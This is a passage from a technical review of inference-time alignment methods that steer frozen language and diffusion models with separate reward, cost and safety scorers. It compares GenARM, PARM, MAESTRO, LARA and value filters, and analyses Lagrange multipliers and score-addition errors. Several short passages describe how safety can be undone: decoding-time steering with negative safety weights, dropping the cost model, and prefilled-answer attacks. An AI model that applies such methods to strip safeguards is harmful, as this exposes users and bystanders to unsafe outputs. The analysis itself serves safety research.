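Experiments in the GenARM paper support the case against scoring fragments with ordinary reward models. GPT-4 compared each method's responses to 300 HH-RLHF prompts with those of a model fine-tuned by DPO, counting a tie as half a win. ARGS, which applies a finished-answer reward model directly to fragments, won 27% of the comparisons, while GenARM won 51%. The two took about the same time to write 128 tokens (7.7 and 7.3 seconds), so extra computation doesn't explain the difference. Transfer-Q, which drafts a continuation for each candidate token, took 131 seconds and won only 34%.

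A newer and stronger reward model doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, Lin and Zhang (2026) ran ARGS with an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. ARGS raised the average helpfulness score, as judged by Gemini, only from 8.03 to 8.12. Using the same reward model to pick the best of 64 finished answers raised it to 8.67. They also tested harmful requests in which the attacker had already written the opening of the answer. These attacks succeeded 54% of the time without steering, 43% with ARGS and 34% with the best of 64. Picking from many finished answers takes a lot of compute, and it can't help when none of them is safe.

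Lin and Zhang's method intervenes only where the language model is uncertain about the next token. At those points it uses the reward model's gradient to choose a token, writes several versions of the passage that follows and keeps the highest-scoring one. It has been tested only with a single reward, so the results provide no evidence about trade-offs between objectives.

### Comparisons with joint training

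Xu and colleagues tested GenARM's separate scorers for helpfulness and harmlessness with a frozen Alpaca-7B, using PKU-SafeRLHF-10K, a dataset in which each pair of answers has one label per objective. GPT-4 judged the answers to 500 prompts. GenARM's trade-off curve was better than that of rewarded soups and comparable to that of models retrained for each weighting, the most favourable result for separate training in text generation.

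Later work is less favourable. *PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the separate scorers with a single one that takes the weights as an input. During training, they drew weights at random and minimised the sum of the objectives' losses under those weights, so the scorer learned the trade-offs directly. They tested it on the same dataset with Alpaca-7B frozen, using 11 weightings.

Besides hypervolume, they measured how well the answers followed the weights. For each weighting, they multiplied each reward by its weight and added the results, then averaged these sums over all the weightings. For instance, with a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, rewards of 3 and −1 give 2.2. Higher is better on both measures.

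| Method | What is combined | Hypervolume | Average weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | Parameters of separate generators | 69.79 | 1.40 |
| MOD | Predictions of separate generators | 89.96 | 2.15 |
| GenARM | One generator and separate scorers | 99.34 | 0.80 |
| PARM | One generator and a joint scorer | 113.38 | 2.59 |

GenARM comes second on hypervolume but last on weighted reward. Its results included good trade-offs, but they clustered together and often didn't match the weights. Lin and colleagues attribute this to conflicts between separately trained scorers. Mismatched scales may also contribute. Xu and colleagues had let the weight on harmlessness go as high as 5 while keeping the weight on helpfulness at or below 1, whereas the PARM comparison kept both between 0 and 1. If the harmlessness scorer produces weaker signals, most weightings in that range would favour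 helpfulness.

PARM also trained for two passes over the data, compared with one for each GenARM scorer. The extra pass can't fully explain PARM's lead, because both methods trained for one pass in a test with three objectives, and the gap was larger there. In that test, scorers with 1.1 billion parameters steered a LLaMA-2 chat model with 7 billion parameters towards helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. PARM reached a hypervolume of 82.12, compared with 44.38 for GenARM.

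*UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) goes further towards joint training. PARM still has some parameters that belong to one objective each, whereas UniARM computes one set of features for all objectives and then uses the weights to scale and shift them. Its training also includes comparisons labelled by the weighted total of all the objectives. On the safety task, Xie and colleagues report a hypervolume 18.5% higher than PARM's and a weighted reward 30.2% higher.

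PARM and UniARM keep the language model frozen and steer it as it writes, but they don't train a separate scorer for each objective. Adding a new objective therefore means retraining the shared scorer, though this takes much less compute than retraining a large language model.

The most direct challenge to separate models comes from Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*. Their method, MAESTRO, trains one language model with reinforcement learning and puts the weights in the prompt, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". No mixing takes place when the model writes. The difficulty lies in deciding which weights to practise on. Weights near the middle of the range worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness, but the trade-off curve collapsed for humour and helpfulness, where training needed more extreme weights. MAESTRO adjusts the choice as it goes, practising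 more on the weights for which the model currently earns the least reward. (Low reward may only mean that a trade-off is hard, so some of this practice could be wasted.)

Lee and colleagues compared MAESTRO with MOD, rewarded soups and models retrained for each weighting, on HH-RLHF, a safety dataset called BeaverTails and a summarisation task. They report that MAESTRO had the best trade-off curve on most tasks. It took 8.95 GPU hours to train, less than half as long as the next fastest method and a tenth as long as retraining for each weighting. This weakens the usual argument that separate models save compute, because if a joint model takes less compute to train than two or three specialists, a developer can add an objective by retraining it. Separate models still make sense for people who can't fine-tune the language model at all, or whose model is far larger than those in the experiment.

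### Computation and access

The methods differ in what they train for $k$ objectives and in what they run for each token.

| Method | Training | Running |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | $k$ generators | 1 merged generator |
| MOD | $k$ generators | $k$ generators |
| DeAL | $k$ scorers | 1 generator with lookahead, $k$ scorers |
| GenARM | $k$ scorers | 1 generator, $k$ scorers |
| PARM, UniARM | 1 joint scorer | 1 generator, 1 scorer |
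| MAESTRO | 1 joint generator | 1 generator |

Small scorers add little to the running time. In the test with three objectives, GenARM took 48.4 seconds to write 512 tokens and PARM took 39.0. GenARM ran two more scorers than PARM, so each one added roughly 4.7 seconds, about 14% of the time the frozen model would need by itself. Lin and colleagues describe PARM as $k$ times faster. That can be true of the scoring but not of the whole system, because the large language model takes most of the time. MOD doesn't have the advantage of small scorers when all its models are the same size.

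Memory is a similar problem. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so three need 42 gigabytes. Shi and colleagues reduce this by storing one shared model and a small set of changes (an adapter) for each objective. In the PARM comparison, each adapter had about 1.5 million parameters, roughly 0.14% of the scorer it modified. Adapters save memory but not much time, because the shared model still has to run once with each adapter.

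Mixing token probabilities also requires a shared vocabulary. If one model treats "locksmith" as a single token and another splits it into "lock" and "smith", their next-token probabilities cover different sets of tokens and can't be added directly. DeAL avoids this requirement because its scorers take text as input, so they can come from a different model family than the language model.

Unlike reranking finished answers, MOD, DeAL and GenARM require access to the language model's probabilities for its candidate tokens. In 2024 Huang and colleagues wrote that no commercial provider gave complete access, and they saw a security reason for caution. They used a harmlessness scorer during decoding to break the safety training of a fine-tuned Dolly model, and succeeded in all four examples. MOD can do the same with a negative weight. When Shi and colleagues gave the helpful model a weight of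 5 and the safe model a weight of −4, the harmlessness score fell to −14.88, from −8.26 for the helpful model alone, while helpfulness barely changed. An attacker with this access doesn't need to train a harmful model, because the safe one already contains the necessary information.

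## How should the weights be chosen, and can a weight enforce a cost limit?

A weight means little until the models' scores are on comparable scales. Engineers can rescale them by scoring a sample of outputs from the reference model and dividing each model's scores by their standard deviation. Engineers still won't know how much harm one standard deviation of the cost score represents. If nearly all the sampled outputs are safe, their cost scores hardly differ, so the standard deviation is small and dividing by it makes trivial differences look large.

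A cost limit needs a zero point as well as a scale. Adding 10 to every cost doesn't change the combined distribution, because the constant cancels when the probabilities are normalized. But an output that met the limit may now exceed it. A cost model trained only on comparisons between answers has no natural zero point. The cost model in Safe RLHF has one because Dai and colleagues also trained it on "safe" or "unsafe" labels.

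If the limit is in the same units as the cost, it is easier to compute the weight from the limit. Changing the units then rescales the costs and the limit together, and the computed weight adjusts so that the system behaves exactly as before.

### The weight as a Lagrange multiplier

Joint training searches for the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ while the policy trains. With separate models, the search can take place after training. The task is to maximise expected reward minus the KL penalty while keeping expected cost at or below the limit $l$. For a given $\lambda$, the solution is again a tilted copy of the reference model:

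$$P_\lambda(x)\;\propto\;P_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\exp\Big(\frac{r(x)-\lambda\,c(x)}{\beta}\Big).$$

Raising $\lambda$ can never raise the expected cost. A small increase $\delta$ multiplies each output's probability by about $1-\delta\,(c-\mathbb{E}[c])/\beta$, so outputs with above-average cost become less likely and the others more likely. Multiplying this change by the cost and averaging over outputs gives the rate at which expected cost falls:

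$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{P_\lambda}[c] = -\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{P_\lambda}(c)}{\beta}.$$

The weight therefore has a strong effect while the likely outputs still differ a lot in cost, and a weak effect once their costs are similar. The results for the three-route example, with $\beta=1$ and routes that are initially equally likely, are as follows.

| $\lambda$ | Fast | Middle | Slow | Expected reward | Expected cost | Fall in cost per unit of $\lambda$ |
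|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 1.67 | 1.32 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 1.29 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.19 |

With a $\lambda$ of 2, the average cost is just under the limit of 0.4. But the robot takes the fast route on about 5% of trips, at a cost of 2, or five times the limit, and the middle route on another 59%, at a cost of 0.5. Nearly two thirds of the trips therefore exceed 0.4, and the average stays below it only because the slow trips cost nothing.

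### Fitting the multiplier to a language model

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* turns this into a procedure, LARA, for a frozen language model. The researchers took 2,000 prompts from BeaverTails, generated 20 answers to each and scored every answer with a reward model and a cost model. They could then estimate the expected cost at any trial value of $\lambda$ without generating new text, by weighting each answer by $e^{(r-\lambda c)/\beta}$ and taking the weighted average of the costs. Because the expected cost can only fall as $\lambda$ rises, a binary search quickly finds the $\lambda$ at which the expected cost equals the limit. They repeated the search on 10,000 random resamples of the data, which took about two minutes, and used the 97.5th percentile of the resulting $\lambda$ values to be cautious.

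The multiplier was 0.6 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, under a cost limit of −4, and 2.0 for a Qwen model of the same size, under a limit of 0.8. The researchers chose a stricter limit for Llama because its costs were already low, so the limits reflect what each model could achieve rather than how much harm is acceptable.

At test time, the system generated 20 answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest $r-\lambda c$. For Llama, the researchers repeated this under a range of limits.

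| Cost limit | Fitted $\lambda$ | Average cost of the chosen answers |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none exists | – |

The chosen answers met every achievable limit. Tightening the limit from −4.25 to −4.50 required a multiplier ten times as large but lowered the average cost by only 0.14. At a multiplier of 17, reward hardly affects the choice. A fitted multiplier this large suggests that the frozen model rarely writes anything safer.

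The LARA paper presents its multiplier as exact for this kind of selection, but it isn't, because picking the top-scoring answer is not the same as sampling from $P_\lambda$. If the robot draws 20 routes at random and takes the one with the highest $r-2c$, it almost always takes the middle route, at a cost of 0.5, although $\lambda=2$ should have met the limit of 0.4. Raising $\lambda$ makes no difference until it passes 3, when the robot always takes the slow route and the cost drops to zero. With many different prompts, these jumps happen at different values of $\lambda$ and largely average out, which is probably why the test results look smooth.

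The paper also proves a bound on the error in the fitted multiplier, but the bound is far too loose to be informative here, and the measured costs are much better evidence. If rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1, $\lambda$ is at most 1, and $\beta$ is 1, the term for having only 20 answers per prompt allows an error of about 345 in the estimated expected cost, when the error can't exceed 2.

When a separate pair of reward and cost models judged the answers, LARA had the best trade-off of the methods that leave the language model frozen, but Safe RLHF, which fine-tunes it, did better. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the choice of $\lambda$ barely mattered. The researchers attribute this to the judge, whose ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. GPT-4o-mini may well have rated overall quality both times. But we would also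 expect this result if raising $\lambda$ mostly improved features that only cost models respond to. In either case, the limit applies to the cost model's scores, so it doesn't cover harm that the cost model misses.

LARA can also supply $r-\lambda c$ to methods that steer each token. The researchers call this version a heuristic because they fit $\lambda$ to whole answers, and the token-level methods don't sample whole answers from $P_\lambda$. The scoring models rated answers from every token-level method they tried with Llama as less helpful but more harmless than the unsteered model's answers.

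The cost is also averaged over prompts. If 95% of prompts lead to answers with a cost of −5 and the other 5% to answers with a cost of 10, the average is −4.25, which meets a limit of −4. An attacker who sends only prompts of the second kind gets answers with a cost of 10 every time. Resampling the calibration prompts doesn't help with this, because it measures only the random variation from drawing prompts like those already in the set.

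### Weights that balance the objectives

Some methods compute weights without a cost limit, by asking for a fair balance between the models. Khalafi, Hounie and colleagues (2025), in *Composition and Alignment of Diffusion Models using Constrained Learning*, look for the distribution $p$ whose largest divergence from any of the models $q_i$ is as small as possible:

$$\min_{p,\,u}\; u \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_i)\le u \ \text{ for every } i.$$

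The solution is the weighted product $\prod_i q_i^{\lambda_i/\sum_j\lambda_j}$, where $\lambda_i$ is the multiplier of the $i$-th constraint. The composition weights are the multipliers, scaled to sum to one. If equal weights would give one model a larger divergence from the result than the others, its multiplier and weight increase.

Khalafi and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion by combining prompts such as "donut" and "turtle" in one picture and measuring how well the picture matched its worst-matched prompt. The score was 22.45 with computed weights, 22.18 with equal weights and 21.52 with a single joint prompt. On another measure, the scores were 0.221, 0.203 and 0.206 respectively. Computed weights did best on both measures, though the gains over equal weights were small.

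Balancing the two models can be the wrong aim for safety. In the warehouse example, the reward model and the cost model are mirror images of each other, so the balanced weights are equal and the expected cost is 0.77, whatever the limit. Suppose the engineers double every cost and retrain the cost model to make it stricter. Equal weights would then lower the expected cost to 0.52 in the original units. But they would also put the combination closer to the cost model than to the reward model, so the balancing rule reduces the weight on cost to about 0.45. This raises the expected cost to 0.58, which undoes part of the engineers' change.

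A second problem in the same work, better suited to safety, is to minimise the divergence from one pretrained model while keeping each expected reward above a threshold. A cost limit is such a threshold with the sign reversed. Khalafi and colleagues fine-tune a model to match the solution, but finding the multipliers doesn't always require fine-tuning. *Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026), which suppresses unwanted concepts in an image generator, describes an algorithm that updates only the multipliers, and cites Khalafi and colleagues for a similar one that finds composition weights. Each limit in that paper is the average divergence between the pretrained model and the unwanted concepts, multiplied by a factor between 2 and 15 that someone still has to choose. *Constrained Diffusers for Safe Planning and Control* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) likewise constrains the distribution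 of plans from a pretrained diffusion model without retraining it.

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, recompute the weights as the language model writes. Their method, RMOD, solves

$$\max_\pi\,\min_w\;\; \kappa\sum_i w_i V_i(\pi) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $V_i$ is the expected final score on objective $i$, $\kappa$ sets the strength of steering, and the weights can't be negative and sum to one. The inner minimum puts the weight where it hurts most, on the objectives with the lowest expected scores. In practice, the frozen model drafts several versions of the next passage, and a trained network for each objective estimates how the finished answer would score. RMOD starts from equal weights, shifts them towards the objectives that are doing worst and keeps the draft with the highest weighted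 estimate. In tests with up to 10 objectives, Son and colleagues report better scores on the worst-served objective than the methods they compared it with.

This stops the system from sacrificing safety when safety is the worst-scoring objective. But it doesn't set a minimum for safety, and which objective counts as worst depends on where each score's zero is set. Suppose three drafts score 8, 5 and 2 for helpfulness and 2, 5 and 8 for safety. The middle draft wins because its lower score is the highest of the three. Adding 4 to every safety score makes the lower scores 6, 5 and 2, so the least safe draft wins instead. The added constant wouldn't change the ranking under an ordinary weighted sum.

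### Problems that no fixed weight can solve

When the robot picks the best of 20 routes, the chosen route's cost jumps from 0.5 to 0 as $\lambda$ passes 3, so no weight reliably gives an average of 0.4. The same difficulty affects a wide class of constrained problems. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a guard who moves between a base and two regions. From the base, the guard must go to either region. From there, the guard can stay or return to the base. The guard has to spend at least a third of the time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at the base.

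The optimal policy flips a coin at every step and so spends a third of the time in each place. If weights replace the two requirements, time at the base earns 1, time in region 1 earns $\lambda_1$ and time in region 2 earns $\lambda_2$.

- If both weights are below 1, the guard returns to the base as often as possible, which is every other step. That leaves half the time for the two regions together, so at least one gets less than a third.
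- If the larger weight is above 1, the guard goes to that region and never leaves.
- If both weights are exactly 1, every place earns the same, and every policy is optimal, including the coin flip and including never leaving region 1.

The best weights are 1 and 1. They give the correct value for the problem, which is a third of the time at the base, but do not show how to achieve it. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) notes that treating a constrained problem as an ordinary one with a fixed multiplier is a mistake called the "scalarization fallacy".

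Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by updating the multipliers during use. Their policy takes the multipliers as an input, and each multiplier rises while the guard is behind on the corresponding requirement and falls while the guard is ahead. Switching between settings in this way produces the right behaviour, which no single setting can do. They tested a version with four regions and required shares of 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met every requirement.

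Separate models suit this well because the user can change the weight between plans without training a policy for every multiplier. With a limit of 0.4 and a step size of 0.5, a fast trip would raise $\lambda$ by 0.8 and a slow one would lower it by 0.2. However, a run of slow trips makes the next trip riskier by lowering $\lambda$. The limit holds only for the long-run average, so a single trip can still exceed it and endanger someone in the loading bay.

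The KL penalty removes most of this difficulty. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that the optimal policy is easy to recover when only one policy maximises the weighted objective. The penalty guarantees this, because mixing two different optimal distributions would lower the average penalty without changing the average weighted reward, so the mixture would be better than either. Expected cost then falls smoothly as $\lambda$ rises, so for every limit between the cost at $\lambda=0$ and the lowest achievable cost, some weight meets it. The penalty also makes the guard's problem solvable. If the reference policy is the coin flip, weights of 1 and 1 make every place equally good, so the penalty makes the reference policy optimal, which is the right answer. Ding and colleagues use an entropy bonus in joint training for a similar purpose. It gives their problem a unique solution, so the training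 algorithm's final policy approaches the optimum, whereas with older methods often only the average over many policies does.

How well this works depends on $\beta$. Without a penalty, the robot does best at an average cost of 0.4 by taking the middle route 80% of the time and the slow one 20%, for a reward of 1.2. With $\beta=1$, a $\lambda$ of about 1.96 meets the limit, but the reward is only 0.99. An error of 0.05 in $\lambda$ then changes the expected cost by about 0.01, which is harmless. With $\beta=0.01$, the right $\lambda$ is about 2.97 and the reward is close to 1.2, but the same error moves the expected cost to 0.49 or 0.12, depending on its direction. A weak penalty therefore brings back the old problem by making the expected cost extremely sensitive to $\lambda$. Anyone who fits a weight to a limit should check how much the cost changes when the weight is slightly off.

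### Weights and filters

A weight can enforce a limit on the average cost, but not on the cost of every output, because no finite weight reduces a probability to zero. Reducing the fast route to 0.1% of trips requires a $\lambda$ of about 4.2, which lowers the expected reward to 0.53 because the middle route also becomes less likely.

A filter removes the forbidden outputs and leaves the rest alone. Suppose the limit is a cost of 1 on any single trip. If the robot samples from the reward model and rejects every fast route, it takes the middle route 82% of the time and the slow one 18%, with a reward of 1.23 and an expected cost of 0.41. The weighted version with $\lambda=2$ has about the same expected cost but a reward of only 0.99, and still takes the fast route on 5% of trips. (The filter does move further from the reference model, with a KL divergence of 0.62 compared with 0.27.)

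In *Safe Score Matching*, Li, Kim and Herbert (2026) build such a filter into the target distribution for a robot's actions, with much the same rules as FISOR. They train a single diffusion policy on this target by trial and error, whereas FISOR learns from recorded data. Neither method combines reward and cost at sampling time. The authors caution that the constraint holds strictly only in theory, because the robot relies on a learned estimate of which actions are safe. They therefore measure its safety in tests and do not claim a guarantee.

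For text, *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) filters individual tokens. A small network estimates the value of an unfinished answer, the probability that the finished answer will be safe if the language model continues as usual. The sampler rejects any token that would bring the value below a threshold $c$ and otherwise keeps the model's own probabilities.

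Suppose that, for the request about the locked car, the language model gives "Slide" a probability of 0.6, "Call" 0.3 and "Sorry" 0.1, and their values are 0.2, 0.95 and 0.99. A threshold of 0.5 removes "Slide" and leaves "Call" at 0.75 and "Sorry" at 0.25. Multiplying each probability by $e^{2V}$ instead, where $V$ is the value, and renormalizing leaves "Slide" at 0.25. If all three values were above 0.5, the threshold would change nothing, but the weighting would still change the probabilities.

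Einbinder and colleagues prove that, with exact values, filtering never makes answers less safe on average, and the chance of a safe answer is at least the threshold $c$ at every point the filter can reach. A threshold of 0.5 therefore guarantees only a 50% chance of a safe answer. If the prompt's value is at or above the threshold, an acceptable next token always exists, because the current value is the average over the possible next tokens and at least one of them must be no worse than the average. If the prompt's value is below the threshold, there may be no acceptable token.

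Their other guarantee limits unnecessary interventions rather than harm. If the language model would answer a prompt safely with probability $p$, the share of its safe answers that the filter disturbs is at most

$$\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

With $p=0.9$, this is 11% at a threshold of 0.5 and about 3% at a threshold of 0.2. The result no longer holds when a network estimates the values, so the researchers set the threshold using a separate collection of safe answers. The user chooses an acceptable rate of unnecessary interventions, $\alpha$, which determines the threshold.

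In practice, the sampler draws a fixed number of candidate tokens and takes the first one that passes. If they all fail, it takes the one with the highest value, which is still below the threshold, so even this filter isn't a hard limit. A system that needs a hard limit would have to stop or refuse when every candidate fails.

The researchers also tested how errors in the estimated values affect the filter and a weighting method, Controlled Decoding. With no added noise, the filter's answers were harmless 93.5% of the time on HH-RLHF, compared with 90.5% for the weighting. On PKU-SafeRLHF the rates were 93.5% and 79.5%, and on BeaverTails 92.5% and 88.5%. The filter was ahead in 14 of 15 comparisons at different noise levels. However, the weighting's strength was only 0.2, the lowest setting in their other tests. At that strength, it can change the ratio of two tokens' probabilities by at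 most a factor of 1.22. The filter's settings allowed it to disturb between 45% and 85% of safe answers. When the researchers varied both methods' settings, the filter stayed closer to the original model's answers, but it balanced safety and helpfulness about as well as the weighting methods or only somewhat better. Its clearest advantage is that it leaves safe answers alone. In all these tests, a Llama model both supplied the safety labels for training and judged the results, so the filter may have learned some of the judge's mistakes.

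### Who can change the weight

Son and colleagues list the ability to reweight objectives at deployment as an advantage of combining them at sampling time. But this also means that whoever runs the sampler can set the safety weight to zero. The warehouse robot would then take the fast route on 57% of trips instead of 5%. Removing the safety training from a jointly trained model takes data and further fine-tuning, whereas changing a weight takes one edit to a settings file. If a developer releases the generator and the cost model as separate files, users can leave out the cost model.

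A provider that runs the sampler on its own computers can fit $\lambda$ to the cost limit and let users choose any value at or above the fitted one. Since expected cost never rises with $\lambda$, every permitted setting meets the average limit on prompts similar to those used for fitting, provided the sampler draws from $P_\lambda$.

The provider also has to hold the weight on reward constant. If a user of the robot leaves the safety weight $\lambda$ at 2 but raises the weight on reward from 1 to 3, the expected cost rises from 0.39 to 0.76, almost twice the limit. Adding a third objective can have a similar effect. For instance, a model that favours short trips would push the robot back towards the loading bay. A fitted weight is therefore valid only for one combination of models, weights, sampler and prompts, and the provider has to fit it again whenever one of them changes.

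## Why can combining models step by step give the wrong samples?

Score addition can sample from the wrong distribution even if the weights are carefully fitted and every model is perfect. It adds the models' weighted scores at every noise level and runs the ordinary sampler on the sum. The sum is the correct score for finished outputs, but generally not for the noisy steps that lead to them.

Suppose a half-denoised plan for the warehouse robot could still become either the fast route or the slow one, with equal probability. It then has a one-in-two chance of ending up fast and a one-in-two chance of ending up safe. Multiplying these gives a one-in-four chance of both, but the true chance is zero because neither route is both fast and safe. Yang and Fukumizu (2026), in *Diffusion Models with Double Guidance*, criticise an earlier method for multiplying probabilities this way. They want to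 generate molecules with two given properties, using two datasets that each record only one of the properties. A finished molecule fixes both properties, apart from independent measurement errors, so multiplying the two probabilities is correct for finished molecules. It can be wrong for a noisy molecule, which could still become many different molecules, because the two properties may be related among them.

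### Moving a logarithm inside an average

Take a reward model $P_r \propto P_{\text{ref}}\,e^{R}$ and a cost model $P_c \propto P_{\text{ref}}\,e^{-C}$, where $R$ and $C$ are the reward and cost of a finished plan $x_0$ and $\beta$ is 1. Let $k(x_t\mid x_0)$ be the probability that added noise turns $x_0$ into the noisy plan $x_t$. The noised version of the reward model is then

$$P_{r,t}(x_t)\;\propto\;\int P_{\text{ref}}(x_0)\,e^{R(x_0)}\,k(x_t\mid x_0)\,dx_0\;=\;P_{\text{ref},t}(x_t)\;\mathbb{E}\big[e^{R}\mid x_t\big].$$

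The average on the right covers every finished plan that $x_t$ could still become under the reference model. The cost model has the same form, with $e^{-C}$ in place of $e^{R}$. With a weight of $w$ on reward and $1-w$ on cost, the intended target is $P_{\text{ref}}\,e^{wR-(1-w)C}$, so the sampler needs the gradient of

$$\log P_{\text{ref},t}(x_t)+\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{wR-(1-w)C}\mid x_t\big].$$

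Score addition instead uses the gradient of

$$\log P_{\text{ref},t}(x_t)+w\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{R}\mid x_t\big]+(1-w)\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-C}\mid x_t\big].$$

The two expressions differ for a noisy plan because it has many endings, and the logarithm of an average is not the average of the logarithms. If the logarithm could move inside the averages, it would cancel the exponentials, and both expressions would become $\log P_{\text{ref},t}(x_t)+\mathbb{E}[wR-(1-w)C\mid x_t]$. That step is valid only when there is only one ending. A finished plan's only ending is itself, so the two expressions agree there. The proposition Li and colleagues use to justify TORA covers only this case. Du and colleagues derive the same mismatch for a plain product of two models and conclude that the sampler, not the models, causes the bad samples.

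The error has a consistent direction. By Hölder's inequality, a standard result about averages, the expression that score addition uses is never smaller than the correct one. For modest differences in reward and cost, the excess is roughly

$$\tfrac12\,w(1-w)\,\mathrm{Var}(R+C\mid x_t).$$

The variance is large when some endings have both high reward and high cost and others have little of either. Score addition therefore favours noisy plans that could still lead to either kind of ending. This effect is strongest when reward and cost rise together, as they do in the "tempting" datasets that make safe offline learning hard.

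Suppose one noisy plan is equally likely to become the fast route (reward 2, cost 2) or the slow route (reward 0, cost 0), while another is certain to become the middle route (reward 1.5, cost 0.5). If both noisy plans are equally likely under the reference model and the weights are equal, the undecided plan should get 38% of the probability, but score addition gives it 48%. The extra probability goes to the fast and slow routes, and is taken from the middle route that equal weights were meant to favour.

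*Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (Soiffer, Squires and colleagues, 2026) explains why the sampler generally can't recover from earlier errors in the last steps, even though the summed score is nearly correct by then. If the weights sum to one, the sum is correct for pure noise and for finished outputs, and wrong only in between. But a sample's final position depends on the whole path. By the time the score is right, the plan already follows one route, and the remaining steps are too small to move it to another.

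### Steering with predictors

A related error affects planners that use separate reward and cost predictors. A network trained by ordinary regression to predict a noisy plan's cost learns the average cost of the plan's possible endings, $\mathbb{E}[C\mid x_t]$, but the correct penalty is $-\log\mathbb{E}[e^{-C}\mid x_t]$. Here the logarithm has moved inside the average. Suppose nine in ten endings have a cost of 0 and the tenth has a cost of 10. The average cost is 1, but the correct penalty is only about 0.1, because denoising can still lead to one of the nine zero-cost endings. A planner that uses these averages is therefore too cautious about costs, and it also undervalues a noisy plan with a small chance of a very high reward.

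Classifier-free guidance isn't exact either. Razafindralambo and colleagues point out that it doesn't sample from the distribution its formula suggests, although they consider it a close approximation. This helps to explain why the guidance strength $w$ had a large effect on cost in SDGD, the planner with a built-in cost limit, even though $w$ shouldn't matter for finished plans, which either meet the limit or don't. If a noisy plan has a 50% chance of meeting the limit, its probability should be multiplied by 0.5. The guidance formula multiplies it by $0.5^{1+w}$, which is 0.25 at $w=1$ and 0.002 at $w=8$. Strong guidance therefore avoids plans whose safety is still undecided, which departs from the target distribution but is useful if the aim is to stay under the limit.

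### A vehicle near the centre of its lane

We can calculate the whole error for Gaussian distributions. Suppose a cost model keeps a vehicle near the centre of its lane, with a variance of 0.01 in its sideways position. A reward model is trained for speed, so its output depends little on sideways position, and its variance is 100. The user gives the two models equal weights.

Multiplying Gaussians adds their weighted inverse variances, so the target has an inverse variance of $0.5\times100+0.5\times0.01\approx50$, or a variance of 0.02. This makes sense because a model that is nearly flat over position should have almost no effect on it beyond halving the weight on cost.

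Soiffer and colleagues prove that when the weights sum to one and the sampler is deterministic, meaning that it adds no fresh noise during denoising, adding the scores instead gives the weighted geometric mean of the variances, here $\sqrt{0.01\times100}=1$. Each sample starts from noise with a variance of 1. The cost model alone would shrink its distance from the centre tenfold, and the reward model alone would enlarge it tenfold. With equal weights, the sum applies half of each change on a logarithmic scale, so the two cancel. A sample that starts 0.8 from the centre therefore finishes at the same distance.

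The theorem doesn't cover samplers that add a little fresh noise at each step. Solving the same equations for that case gives a variance of about 0.09, which is better but still more than four times the target.

| Method | Variance | Chance of straying more than 0.5 from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Intended combination | 0.02 | 0.04% |
| Score addition with fresh noise | 0.09 | 10% |
| Score addition without fresh noise | 1 | 62% |

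Fresh noise helps because it partly erases the effect of the early steps, so the final position depends more on the late steps, where the summed score is nearly right. The update rule for TORA adds no fresh noise, so the deterministic result is the closer comparison. The error has no upper limit. If the variances are $\varepsilon$ and $1/\varepsilon$, the deterministic sampler always produces a variance of 1, while the correct variance shrinks towards zero with $\varepsilon$.

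Tuning the weights by trial and error can hide the problem. With a weight of about 0.925 on cost, the deterministic sampler produces the intended variance of 0.02. An engineer who tried weights until the vehicle stayed in its lane would find this setting and might never notice that the sampler was at fault. But this fix works for only one quantity at a time. Suppose the reward model also holds the vehicle's speed close to a desired value, with a variance of 0.01, while the cost model has a variance of 100 for speed. Equal weights should give both position and speed a variance of 0.02. The adjusted weight achieves this for position but gives speed a variance of 50, and no other single weight corrects both.

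Sometimes the target distribution doesn't exist. Soiffer and colleagues show that a weighted product of centred Gaussians is a proper distribution only if the weighted sum of their inverse variances is positive, which may not hold when a weight is negative. Suppose a model of harmful positions has a variance of 0.01 and a weight of −1, and the reference model has a variance of 100 and a weight of 2. The weighted sum is $0.02-100$, which is negative, so the product keeps growing with distance from the harmful positions and can't be normalised. The formula for the deterministic sampler still gives a variance of a million, so the sampler would return positions without any sign that something was wrong. The warehouse walls limit real positions, but the sampler would still tend to push positions up against them.

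### Texts that start well and end badly

With language models, an unfinished text also has many possible endings. Suppose someone has locked their keys in the car. A helpful model and a harmless model each begin the reply with "Take" or "Call", with equal probability. After "Take", the helpful model gives "a wire" a probability of 0.99 and "a taxi" 0.01, while the harmless model gives "a wire" 0.01 and "a taxi" 0.99. After "Call", both models give "a locksmith" and "the dealer" 0.5 each.

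| Reply | Helpful model | Harmless model | Mixing whole texts | Mixing step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a wire | 0.495 | 0.005 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Take a taxi | 0.005 | 0.495 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
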